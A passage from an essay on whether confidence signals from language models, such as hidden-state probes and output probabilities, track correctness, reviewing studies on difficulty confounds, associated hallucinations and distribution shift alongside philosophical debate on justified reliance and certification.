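Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers belong to the same question. A score that depends only on the question has a within-question AUROC of exactly 0.5, because every such pair is a tie. When researchers collect only one answer per question, λ is 0, so the AUROC cannot show whether the probe distinguishes right from wrong answers to the same question.

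Difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC. On 192,000 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, an estimate of each problem's difficulty that ignored the text of the solution reached 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 for published probes of reasoning. Bulut also rebuilt the closest published result, apparently David's four-token probe from the previous section. The copy scored 0.849 across problems but 0.496 among solutions to the same problem, where it did no better than chance at any of the ten points Bulut tested. Sorting David's problems into easy and hard had already accounted for about 0.77, and differences in difficulty inside each group could account for the rest.

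These results don't prove that early hidden states contain nothing more. In a separate test on two small models, a baseline that used only the question and the model's identity scored 0.83, and adding fifteen measurements from the first 512 tokens raised it to 0.85. The 95% interval for the gain runs from −0.054 to 0.167, so the gain could be large enough to be useful. Bulut accepts that larger models, other subjects or later points in the reasoning might give a different answer.

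A probe can also succeed by detecting how recent a question's subject is. If a test combines easy questions about older facts with questions about events after the model's training data ends, "correct" and "older" become nearly the same label, and a probe can score well just by detecting mentions of 2025. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes this problem and avoids it by adding obscure older facts, which the model probably saw in training but still gets wrong. It counts a probe as evidence about the model's internal state only to the extent that the probe outperforms a classifier using features of the question, such as its year, subject, length and keywords. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues made a similar comparison, and their probe outperformed the baseline on birth years and cities but mostly did worse on trivia.

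### Errors that rest on learned associations

Better tests can remove the effects of difficulty and dates. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, raise a doubt that would remain. They argue that hidden states mainly show whether a network is recalling something it learned about the subject, and that it can reach a falsehood by the same route as a fact. In their example, Barack Obama and Chicago appear together so often in training text that the association can produce both "studied in the city of Chicago", which they treat as correct, and "was born in the city of Chicago", which is wrong. (The example works better than they intended. Obama taught law in Chicago, but he studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.)

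They call the second sentence an associated hallucination, an error based on a learned association with the subject. An unassociated hallucination has no such basis, as when a model that knows nothing about a woman called Brenda Johnston names Portland as her birthplace.

To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers gave 12,293 prompts to two open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Each prompt asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, and Wikidata supplied the ground truth. They then blocked attention, the mechanism that carries information from one token to later ones, so that nothing could flow from the person's name. If an answer depends on what the model learned about that person, blocking the name should change the output probabilities a great deal. They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

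JS = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / mᵢ), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2

Here p and q are the probabilities before and after blocking. If only two continuations matter and blocking changes their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.10. If it changes them only to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.01.

The cutoff was the average divergence for the correct answers. Wrong answers above it counted as associated, and the rest as unassociated. For Llama this gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The cutoff is strict, since some correct answers necessarily fall below their own average. An error just below the cutoff may depend on the name as much as many correct answers do, so the share of errors counted as associated (16%) depends partly on the choice of cutoff.

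Earlier research described recall in three steps. Early layers gather information about the person at the tokens of the name, middle layers carry it to the last token, and upper layers pick out the requested attribute. When Cheang and colleagues disrupted each step, the disruptions that changed correct answers most also changed associated errors most, while unassociated errors changed much less. This was bound to happen for the middle step, because they had used attention to label the errors. They treat the results for the other two steps as independent support, though the first is not fully independent, since information at the name can reach the last token only through attention.

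The hidden states showed the same division. In Llama's middle layers, the states at the name had almost the same average magnitude for associated errors as for correct answers, but were about 5% smaller for unassociated errors. At the last token, the cosine similarity between states (1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles) began at about 0.9 within every group. By layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.2 within the correct answers and within the associated errors, but only to about 0.5 within the unassociated errors. The states seem to diverge as information about each person reaches the last token, and to stay close to what the prompts' shared wording produces when little arrives.

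The researchers then tested detectors on each kind of error separately, training a new probe each time on 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect answers. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama.

| Signal | Correct answers against unassociated errors | Correct answers against associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
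| Answer probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.84 | 0.62 |

For Mistral, the last-token probe scored 0.92 and 0.63. Popularity, measured by monthly views of the person's Wikipedia page, contains no information about the model's state, yet it detected unassociated errors about as well as the answer probability did. On associated errors, both were no better than guessing, while the last-token probe did somewhat better, with an interval from 0.66 to 0.72. The overlapping groups are therefore partly separable, and the hidden states contain some information about truth that the answer probability lacks. The evidence supports the claim in the paper's subtitle that internal states "mainly" reflect recall.

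Training a model to refuse questions gave the same result. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep answering those it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% of answerable questions it wrongly refused. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it still refused only 33% of new questions that had led to such errors.

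*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by sorting questions according to how strongly the entities in the question and the answer occur together. As the association grew stronger, the model stated higher confidence and repeated its most common answer more often over ten runs, even when that answer was wrong. Where the association was strongest, most detection methods performed barely above chance.

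### Why these errors matter most for reliance

Cheang and colleagues divided the people in their questions into three groups by popularity. In the least popular group, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. In the most popular group, 52% of the answers were correct, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors. Users probably ask about famous subjects more often than a random sample of Wikidata entries would, so they would see associated errors more often than the overall count suggests.

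A confidence threshold further increases the proportion of errors that are associated. If a threshold applied to 100 answers about the most popular people passes 90% of the correct answers, 90% of the associated errors and 10% of the unassociated errors, about 63 answers remain, of which 47 are correct. Accuracy rises from 52% to 75%, but the proportion of errors that are associated rises from 29% to 79%. A perfect detector of unassociated errors would leave 52 correct answers and 14 associated errors, an accuracy of 79%. The pharmacist, who needed an answer to be about 92% likely to be correct before relying on it, would still have to check every remaining answer.

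A probe can have this limit and still have a good AUROC. A single probe that matched both last-token figures in the table would have an AUROC of about 0.86 on these 100 answers. Readers also have the least reason to doubt the answers that pass, since those answers make plausible claims about well-known subjects.

These figures come from two models released in 2024, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, answering questions about relatives and birthdays. Associated errors may be much rarer when a newer model names a drug's target, but the distinction still matters there. If the model associated the name "sotorasib" with KRAS mutations in general and answered G12D, that would be an associated error, and a probe for recall could give it a high score.

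### Two answers to the same question

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tests the claim about difficulty both across questions and within individual questions. Its main model, Ouro-RLTT, is a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. The probe described earlier reads hidden states from all four passes over the first 48 tokens of reasoning.

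Results from 1,164 logic puzzles fit the sceptic's account well. Adding hidden states to a baseline of token confidence raised the AUROC by 0.153. When the baseline also contained six facts about each puzzle, such as the length of the proof, the gain fell to 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Whether the interval included zero depended on arbitrary differences in how the questions were divided for cross-validation, and it excluded zero in 16 of 31 random variations. However, the baseline was generous, because one of the six facts was which option is correct, and nobody would know that for a new question.

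The result is harder for the sceptic to explain when the comparison is between answers to the same puzzle. The 74% success rate reported earlier for telling right answers from wrong ones in this case has an interval from 64% to 83%, and the baseline's rate was 52%. At least on these puzzles, the hidden states reflected how a particular attempt was going.

The probe's scores may have reflected how soon an answer came. In 78% of a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer came sooner than the right one. The probe favoured the right answer in 76% of those pairs but in only 52% of the others. On school maths problems, it favoured the right answer in 53% of pairs, and in 57% with a related model. Both results are compatible with chance. The maths result agrees with Bulut's finding of no clear signal within problems. On the logic puzzles, the text classifier mentioned earlier did as well as the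 probe, so the information was also available to an outside reader.

The within-question result is evidence against the claim that probes detect only difficulty. It has little bearing on the claim about recall, because the puzzles supply every fact needed to solve them and the model doesn't have to recall anything about a subject. A smaller result is more relevant to confident errors. When every other readable sample agreed with an answer, the probe still separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.69 (interval 0.60 to 0.77). Only 36 of these 1,855 answers were wrong, but checking for agreement among samples would have missed all 36.

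### What a probe adds to the network's own output

A probe may detect something real that the model's output probabilities already show. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered YES every time. A probe on its hidden states still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, on forms of proof absent from the probe's training data. The AUROC was about 0.90 even when the invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one. Difficulty and familiar vocabulary cannot easily explain this result.

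But the researchers also subtracted the logit for NO from the logit for YES, which requires no probe or training, and this difference alone had an AUROC of 0.887. It was larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones but always positive, so the model always chose YES. Moving the threshold from zero to a fitted value raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The probe's lead over the logits was 0.076 in this model and only 0.008 in a version with 8 billion parameters. When models wrote free-form answers, ten features of the visible text matched or beat the hidden-state probes.

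Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) made a similar comparison in *Confidence Without Cause*, but their probe predicts whether irrelevant details will disturb a model's confidence in the answer to a physics problem, rather than whether the answer is correct.

In one problem from Mishra and colleagues, the task is to find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s, and the prompt also mentions the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered 36 J whether the floor measured 10, 20, 40 or 80 m². But the log-probability of that answer was 1.03 nats lower with the largest floor than with the smallest, which made the answer about 36% as probable. The researchers built 155 families of four prompts like these and used algebra software to verify that the changes could not affect the answer. They called a family sensitive if the log-probability of the correct answer fell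 by at least 0.5 nats from the first prompt to any of the others. Of 140 labelled families, 70 were sensitive for Qwen and 32 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 25 of these were sensitive for both. The largest drops came when the irrelevant number nearly matched the answer, as when a prompt mentioned a torque of 6.9 N·m and the correct answer was 6.928 N·m.

Sceptics see this as direct evidence for their view, because answer probability, one of the most widely used confidence signals, responded to a detail that has no bearing on correctness.

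The probe read the last token of the prompt at layer 18 and predicted sensitivity with an AUROC of 0.760. Mishra and colleagues compared it with fitted entropy, a classifier trained on the same labels that uses only the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. Fitted entropy reached 0.727. The probe's lead on the 135 families in this comparison was 0.033 (interval −0.074 to 0.141), so it is unclear from these data which is better. If they had compared the probe only with a classifier that read the words of the prompt, the probe's lead would have been 0.11.

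Another probe, trained to predict whether the model's answer would be correct, scored 0.766 on the sensitivity labels, slightly above the probe trained to predict sensitivity. The two targets clearly overlap, presumably because models are more easily disturbed on hard problems. Some of the signal is separate, since the sensitivity probe kept an AUROC of 0.738 after the researchers removed the part that correctness explained. The evidence that the sensitivity probe works in new areas of physics is weak. It scored 0.750 with whole areas held out, but at this sample size the researchers could not distinguish that from the result with shuffled labels (p = 0.37).

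### Whether the number is the model's own degree of belief

Researchers often describe a probe score or an output probability as the model's confidence. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) ask whether such numbers measure credences, the philosophical term for degrees of belief. On the account they use, a credence is a mental state that, together with what an agent wants, explains what the agent does, so a number calculated from a system is not necessarily a credence.

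They argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models generally mean it literally. A model that imitated a well-calibrated person would give useful probabilities, but it would not satisfy researchers who want honest models, because they want the stated probability to match something inside the model.

Keeling and Street find it plausible but unproven that models have credences, or degrees of belief. Probes can predict better than chance whether a sentence is true, so hidden states contain information about truth. But a probe would also succeed if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with truth. Even a state that resembled belief might not come in degrees. The results of Cheang and colleagues suggest a less exotic possibility than desire, which is that the probe detects a state of recalling something. That state often accompanies truth but isn't an estimate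 of it.

Keeling and Street then argue that even if models do have credences, the usual methods may fail to track them. When a model states a figure, the figure depends partly on chance. Repeating the question and counting the answers reduces that problem, but the counts depend on settings the user chooses. At a sampling temperature near 0, a model gives the same answer almost every time, however uncertain it may be. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1 and sampling from all possible tokens, which removes the distortion. But they say this still leaves unexplained why a credence would show up in the counts at all.

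Output probabilities raise another difficulty, because they belong to tokens and credences belong to propositions. Someone has to state a rule that connects the two. Suppose a prompt asks whether sotorasib acts on KRAS G12C, and the next token is "Yes" with probability 0.60, "sure" with 0.10, "No" with 0.15, "probably" with 0.12 and "triangle" with 0.03. Keeling and Street consider three rules:

| Rule | Credence in this example | Their objection |
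|---|---|---|
| Take the probability of "Yes" | 0.60 | "Sure" also affirms the claim |
| Add up all affirmative tokens | 0.70 | Irrelevant tokens such as "triangle" take up some of the probability |
| Divide affirmative tokens by affirmative and negative ones | 0.82 | "Probably" also expresses an attitude to the claim, but the rule ignores it |

A better rule would have to combine the probability of the word "probably" with the degree of confidence the word expresses, and they see no obvious way to do that. Rewording the question also changes the probabilities, even though the proposition stays the same.

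These objections show that no simple rule makes an output probability equal to a credence, but a measurement can be informative without being identical to what it measures. The height of the mercury in a thermometer is not itself a temperature, but it indicates one, and averaged readings from a noisy instrument can still track a quantity. The missing explanation is the more serious problem, and work since 2024 supplies part of it. In the steering experiments on Llama-3.3-70B described earlier, the same internal directions influenced both the model's stated confidence and its decisions to delegate, which is the kind of causal role a credence should have.

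The argument suggests that there would be good reason to call a decoded quantity a degree of belief if it varied by degrees, stayed the same when the claim was reworded, and affected what the network does in the way that confidence in the claim would. Accurately predicting which answers are correct is not enough, because a measure of difficulty can do that. Influence on behaviour is not enough either, since a network could act on a signal of familiarity as readily as on an estimate of truth.

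### When a stand-in is good enough

Keeling and Street grant that if the aim is a calibrated probability, any observable signal that provides one will do, whether or not it reflects a credence. A reliabilist needs this point. Similarly, a calendar is a good guide to when a driver in Oslo should fit winter tyres, even though it does not measure temperature.

The reliabilist cares about Iizuka's condition that the signal keep a stable relation to the world. Suppose a probe detects recall perfectly, and let r be the share of recalled answers that are true. The label on a recalled answer should then show r and no more, because the probe treats true and false memories alike. If every correct answer from Llama counts as recalled, r was 3,506 / (3,506 + 1,406), or 71%, over all of Cheang and colleagues' questions and 79% for the most popular people. Neither figure is high enough for the pharmacist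 to skip a check. If r for drug targets were 97%, she could rely on recalled answers regardless of what the probe detects.

A signal can help with a decision even if the theory of what it tracks is wrong. In the looped-model study, a probe that used the reasoning up to the final-answer line helped choose which answers to keep. When 70% of answers were kept, 92.6% of them were right, compared with 88.4% when the choice was based on simple features such as length and token confidence. However, once several samples were finished, the earlier probe, which used only the first 48 tokens, gave no measurable improvement over a baseline that included agreement among the samples.

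An irrelevant detail in a question can change a model's confidence without changing whether its answer is correct. A system that accepts only answers above a fixed probability could accept the correct answer of 36 J when the question mentions a 10 m² laboratory, but reject it when the laboratory is 80 m². Developers can test for this by changing details that should not matter. A signal that passes these tests may still fail to track correctness under new conditions.

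To estimate r, a developer also needs a test with enough associated errors, which depends as much on the choice of subjects as on the number of questions. In the least popular group of subjects that Cheang and colleagues tested, about 1 error in 95 was associated, compared with more than 1 in 4 in the most popular group. A supplier that tested mostly obscure drugs could therefore grade thousands of answers and find very few of the errors that a pharmacist asking about well-known drugs is most likely to miss. Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting a detector's performance separately for the two kinds of error and adding outside checks, such as retrieval from reference sources.

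## The view that users need reasons of their own

Some philosophers hold that a user who knows nothing about the tests described so far is not justified in relying on a confidence signal, even one that has passed them all. On their view, however accurate the signal is, users should give it weight only if they can say why it deserves it.

Two doctors, Hassan and Lindqvist, use the same software to assess photographs of moles. Each sees the label "benign, 95%", believes it and sends the patient home, and both moles are benign. Hassan has read the validation report, in which specialists compared the labels with biopsies of 2,000 moles and found that the 95% labels were right about 95% of the time. Lindqvist found the program on her computer and has not read the report.

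Internalists say that only Hassan's belief is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* describes internalism as the thesis that someone with knowledge or a justified belief has, or can have, access to its basis. Externalists deny that such access is necessary. The simplest form of reliabilism, an externalist theory, treats the two doctors alike because the same reliable process produced both beliefs.

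### Why accuracy may not be enough

In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour invented Norman, who is reliably clairvoyant but does not know it. Norman believes, correctly but for no reason he can give, that the president is in New York. Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp does not know that a device in his head gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. Many people feel that neither man is justified, and *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) calls the cases classic counterexamples to the claim that reliability is sufficient for justification. It proposes to repair reliabilism with higher-order defeat, in which a reason to doubt the source of a belief cancels the justification the source would otherwise give. Lindqvist may have such a reason if she knows that many programs display percentages that mean very little.

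BonJour later argued that externalism gives people only conditional reasons. Lindqvist can say, "If this software is reliable, I have good reason to think the mole is benign," but she needs a further reason to believe that the software is reliable. *Externalism and Conditional Reasons* disputes this objection, so philosophers have not settled the point.

Internalism has trouble with a different case. Suppose the company secretly replaces the software overnight with a version that shows 95% for almost every mole. Hassan's belief is now as badly founded as Lindqvist's, but it would be harsh to call him unreasonable. His reasons are as good as they were yesterday, yet they no longer make his belief likely to be true. Vahid (2017), in *Internalism and externalism in epistemology*, says both sides have made significant compromises over such difficulties and a pluralist account of justification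 is now a serious option. The philosopher Bob Beddor surveys hybrid theories that combine reliabilism with the requirement that a belief fit the person's evidence.

The practical argument for reasons, which is independent of intuitions about clairvoyants, is that users can't choose to rely on reliable signals unless they have some way to identify them. An accurate confidence score of 95% looks the same on a screen as a worthless one, so somebody has to check the signal's track record to tell them apart.

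### What reflective knowledge requires

*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) gives a demanding account of reflective knowledge. A person with such knowledge understands the basis on which a claim counts as true or, where she lacks that understanding, consistently evaluates the reliability of her sources. She also has a duty to do both in her own area of competence.

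One of Hila's examples is the existence of transfinite numbers, which are larger than every finite number. A student can accept the result because mathematicians accept the proof, or she can work through the proof herself. Deferring to the mathematicians is reasonable only because some people have worked through it. Hila concludes that reliable sources pass knowledge on, but that knowledge grows only when people examine the reasons for it.

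On this account, language models meet only the reliabilist standard. They pass on information that people have already reasoned through, without access to the reasons that make it well founded. Hila adds that models depend on data selected by people and cannot evaluate evidence themselves. The claim about evidence needs qualifying, because *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, describes research agents that compare findings across several sources and backtrack when the findings conflict. Even if a model lacks reflection, its user can still be justified in relying on it, as the user of a thermometer can.

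Hila's stronger argument is that users have less incentive to work through problems themselves as models improve. Students may learn less, professionals may become worse at noticing errors, and the stock of well-examined information that models draw on may stop growing. Hila presents this as a threat, not a measured effect, and acknowledges that stagnation could create new incentives to reason.

Testing a confidence signal requires graders who can establish the right answer without the model. If pharmacists stop reading the literature because a well-tested signal makes it unnecessary, the supplier will eventually have nobody to grade answers about new drugs. Each pharmacist's reliance could be justified at the time, even though together they are losing the expertise that justifies it.

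Hila's conditions also set different requirements for different people. A tested signal helps a patient evaluate a source, which may be all that reflective knowledge requires of someone outside the field. The pharmacist works within her own area of competence, where she has a duty to apply the highest standard available. Following that duty strictly would eliminate most of the time the signal could save her. It seems more reasonable to apply the duty to her decision about which answers to check, since she already relies on clinical trials she has not repeated.

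### Reliability with the user included

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, start from computational reliabilism, the theory Durán developed with Nico Formanek. They accept its main claim but point out that it already requires people to give explicit reasons for thinking a system reliable, so it was never purely externalist. They object that it attributes reliability to the computer alone, although the beliefs in question belong to people.

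Schmidt and Blatt give the example of a rescue robot that a police officer might steer through a suspected bomb laboratory. The robot, from the German research project KIARA, has a screen that labels an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced officer may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The same label can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another. Schmidt and Blatt call the system's own accuracy "computer reliability" and the accuracy of the resulting beliefs "human-computer reliability".

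The two doctors show how far these can differ. Suppose all 2,000 moles in the validation report came from adults, and the 95% label is right only 60% of the time for children. If a fifth of the patients are children, Lindqvist, who believes every 95% label, is right in

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88

of cases. Hassan knows whom the test covered and relies on the label only for adults, so he is right in 95% of the cases where he relies on it. Even a strict externalist now has to care what the doctors know, because it changes how often their beliefs are true.

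For the same reason, an officer who uses the robot's radiation map needs to understand what it leaves out. The current map can show radiation from solid objects, but a contaminated laboratory may have other sources. Gamma rays can also mask alpha or beta rays, and the map does not show this. Schmidt and Blatt want any certificate for the robot to cover the officer's training as well as the equipment.

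They also argue that the threshold for reliability rises with the ethical stakes. In an example well known among philosophers, you remember that your bank opens on Saturdays and decide to deposit a cheque tomorrow instead of queuing today. People tend to say that you know the bank will be open if a delay would cost you only a small fine, but that you need to check if a delay would be disastrous. Pragmatic encroachment is the idea that practical stakes affect knowledge or justification. Opponents reply that the stakes affect only what you should do, not what you know.

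The two sides can often give the same advice, since the earlier decision rule already raises the required probability when an error would do more harm. Schmidt and Blatt say that higher stakes also call for more elaborate reasons, and statistics supports this. If a test of n cases finds no errors, the highest error rate e that is still plausible at the 95% level satisfies (1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives e ≈ 3/n. A test of 300 cases with no errors therefore supports an error rate below about 1%. Supporting a rate below 0.1% requires about 3,000 cases with no errors.

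Few users can assess such evidence, so Schmidt and Blatt assign the task to certifiers, institutions that test systems against recognised standards and are themselves open to scrutiny. Most users can then justify their reliance by citing the certifier's testimony. The certifier needs what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, a document that lists the system's main elements, how they interact, the problems its developers expect in particular uses and what the developers have done about those problems. Schmidt and Blatt compare this document to the technical documentation that the European Union's AI Act requires for general-purpose AI.

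A construction model for a probe would have to include what the probe's training labels recorded, which part of the network the probe reads, and how the developer graded the answers. A certifier would find this easier for a robot with a few functions than for a chatbot that people can ask about anything. The robot example illustrates the argument but does not test it, so whether certification improves people's beliefs still has to be tested empirically.

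### Seven claimed differences between human and machine judgement

A more radical position is that no certificate could give a language model's output the same standing as a judgement. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) describe text generation as a random walk through a network of possible tokens. The model moves towards likely continuations, and they claim that nothing inside it separates true continuations from false ones. They list seven "fault lines" between this process and human judgement, some of which are much more relevant to confidence signals than others.

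| Fault line | Claimed difference | Bearing on a confidence signal |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | People start from perception and social life, models from text | The signal cannot reflect facts that the input leaves out |
| Parsing | People interpret situations, models split text into tokens | Wording may change the signal when the claim is the same |
| Experience | People use memories and learned concepts, models use statistical associations | A familiar association may give a falsehood a high score |
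| Motivation | People have goals and emotions, models do not | None, unless it changes accuracy |
| Causality | People reason about causes, models follow correlations | The signal may fail when a correlation changes |
| Metacognition | People monitor uncertainty and can withhold judgement, models cannot | Direct, if true |
| Value | People bear the consequences of their judgements, models do not | Someone else must answer for errors |

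Most of these are reasons to test a signal on particular kinds of cases, which a tester can do without deciding whether the model really judges. The exception is the entry on metacognition, where Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that language models lack metacognition entirely and that their statements of uncertainty are only linguistic constructions.

This is too strong as a general claim. Ackerman's delegation game and the steering experiments on Gemma, both described earlier, are evidence against it. Marchal and colleagues credit frontier models with "nascent metacognitive abilities", but note that the models often misjudge the limits of their knowledge. A model must generate some output, but that output can be "I don't know". Even if the network monitored nothing, its operator could withhold low-scoring answers.

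None of this evidence would refute their other main claim. They use the word "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language takes the place of evaluating evidence, and say that it persists even when outputs are accurate and calibrated. They see the harm as people receiving a finished answer without going through the work of judgement, and no improvement in a confidence signal could remove that harm.

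But this objection would also apply to a printed table of drug doses, which supplies finished answers that few people think a nurse should derive again. A signal with a known record also leaves its user something to judge. The pharmacist is evaluating a source when she compares 95% with her threshold, notices that her question concerns a child and decides to look the answer up. If she reads "95%" as simply "yes", she is doing what Quattrociocchi and colleagues fear. Their proposed remedy fits this distinction, because they want disclosures to state which claims have evidence behind them and when an expression of confidence is merely stylistic.

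### Relying on experts one cannot check

The oldest reply to internalists is that almost everybody relies on people whose evidence they cannot assess. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) observes that there is too much relevant evidence, much of it available only after long training, and that "intellect is too small and life too short". If beliefs held on an expert's authority were unjustified, most of what educated people believe would be unjustified too. Hila largely agrees, and gives the example of commuters who cross a bridge without knowing any structural engineering.

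*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) applies this to people subject to automated decisions. It says that they cannot reasonably be expected to evaluate a model's reliability themselves, because doing so takes statistical and computational expertise. The model's developers and the authorities that use it are responsible for showing that it is reliable.

The reply shows that users don't have to understand each answer themselves. It does less to justify relying on the signal on Lindqvist's screen, because trust in experts usually comes with support that she lacks. Marchal and colleagues point to peer review, professional rewards for truthfulness and penalties for dishonesty. Similarly, the commuter has never seen the engineer's calculations but knows that bridges are inspected. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that AI systems are taking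 over the work of assessing claims without a matching transfer of accountability.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, raises a further difficulty for the comparison. Philosophers usually define testimony as requiring an intention to communicate, which present models probably lack. Bell therefore treats a model as if it were a human witness where the similarities are relevant, without claiming that it is one. This lets Bell borrow questions from the philosophy of expertise, including whether an expert's judgement should replace one's own or count as one piece of evidence among others.

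Arithmetic supports treating a calibrated signal as one piece of evidence among others. Suppose the label shows 95%, which is odds of 19 to 1 that the answer is right, but the answer contradicts something the pharmacist remembers from a recent conference. If, among answers labelled 95%, such conflicts are ten times as common with wrong answers as with right ones, the odds fall to 1.9 to 1, a probability of about 66%, and she should check the answer. She would lose this information if she let the signal replace her own view. A user's own reasons can therefore be valuable even when she does not need them to justify relying on the signal in ordinary cases.

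### What a minimal requirement would be

These arguments do not refute a more modest demand. Before relying on a signal, a user should know who tested it, on what cases, and who is responsible for errors, or have good reason to think that a responsible institution has settled these matters for her kind of use. Reliabilists can accept much of this, since Sosa's conditions, described earlier, already require a non-arbitrary reason to assume that an instrument is reliable.

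A short note beside the pharmacist's figure could be enough: "In May, hospital pharmacists graded 1,240 answers about adult medicines that this version of the model had labelled 95%. They found 1,178 correct. The test did not cover children's doses. Report errors to the medicines information desk." Without knowing what a hidden state is, the pharmacist can see that 95% of the graded answers were correct, and that the note gives her no reason to rely on the figure for a question about a six-year-old.

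Who runs the test matters because a supplier can choose easy questions or report the best of several attempts. An independent tester using questions the supplier has not seen removes much of that risk. The description of the cases should include the model version, because Hassan's report became worthless when the company changed the software. It should also include how the testers established the right answers.

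Responsibility for errors matters for accuracy as well as ethics. People who must explain or pay for errors have a reason to look for them, and each error they report adds a graded case that a planned test may have missed. This is compatible with Dorsch and Deroy's view that users need not place moral trust in a machine, because the responsibility rests with the people around it.

A workable division of duties would make the supplier responsible for the published record and for announcing changes to the model. The hospital would decide whether the record fits its patients, set the threshold and train its staff. The pharmacist would stay within the tested cases, act on her own doubts and report mistakes. If the supplier had misreported the test, she would not be at fault for relying on the report. For high-impact actions, *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends that operators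 also record a justification in their own words. That makes sense before an irreversible treatment, but for a routine question, writing a justification could take as long as checking the answer.

An internalist can ask what justifies trust in the tester, and then in whoever oversees the tester. No user can follow that chain to its end. Schmidt and Blatt end the chain at institutions that outsiders can criticise, and they limit their claim to liberal democracies, where free speech makes misconduct more likely to be exposed. The justification for the commuter's trust in the bridge inspectors ends at a similar point, so a stricter rule for confidence signals would need a special justification.

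Someone at home who asks a general chatbot about a medicine will often have none of this information, so she should ignore the percentage when deciding whether to check the answer.

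## Whether a good record supports trust in the next answer

Suppose the pharmacist has a published record like the one in the previous section, showing that 1,178 of 1,240 answers labelled "95%" were right in May. In October the same label appears beside an answer about a drug she has never dispensed. The record would apply directly if her question were drawn at random from the kind of questions the testers graded. But the questions, the documents or the model may have changed since May. Even if nothing has changed, 95% is an average over the whole batch, and her question may be of a kind on which the model did much worse.

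### Tests under changed conditions

Researchers call a difference between the tested cases and later ones distribution shift. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, an early large study of how this shift affects confidence, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on two standard collections of photographs, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. As the distortions grew stronger, accuracy fell and the gap between confidence and accuracy widened. Temperature scaling, fitted on undistorted images, gave a low calibration error when the distortion was slight and a much higher one when it was strong.

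A single temperature can correct only the amount of overconfidence present in the images used to fit it. Suppose scaling brings a network's confidence to 90%, matching its accuracy, and blurring the images then lowers accuracy to 60% but confidence only to 80%. A higher temperature would close the gap, but choosing it requires labeled blurred images.

Performance declined less when ten separately trained networks were combined than with temperature scaling, and five networks gave most of the benefit. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, the method with the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images had the best Brier score on strongly shifted ones. A developer who chose the most accurate method on ordinary images would therefore have missed the one with the best score on the shifted images.

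For a language model, the shift is more often a change of subject or task. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained a probe on each of seven question sets and tested it on the other six. The probes transferred fairly well among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but poorly to and from biology and maths. This fits the earlier result for a trivia-trained probe, which worked on birth years but not on story problems. The pharmacist's questions are closest to the biology set, so a good record on trivia would give her little reason to trust the probe on them.

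The researchers attribute the failures to differences in the directions of the probes' weights. The cosine similarity between two probes was usually below 0.5, and it was above 0.7 for a pair that transferred well. Across all pairs, similarity accounted for about 35% of the variation in how much performance dropped. Calling the probes "orthogonal" overstates this result. The main model's hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude. Two probes with a similarity of 0.4 would therefore have a good deal in common, even if not enough to be interchangeable.

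Neither training on a mixture of the six other sets nor using a more complex probe containing 16 small networks solved the problem. Adding questions from the target set to the mixture brought performance close to that of a probe trained on the target set alone. The practical remedy is therefore to grade questions of the kind people will ask, which is also the part of building a probe that takes the most work.

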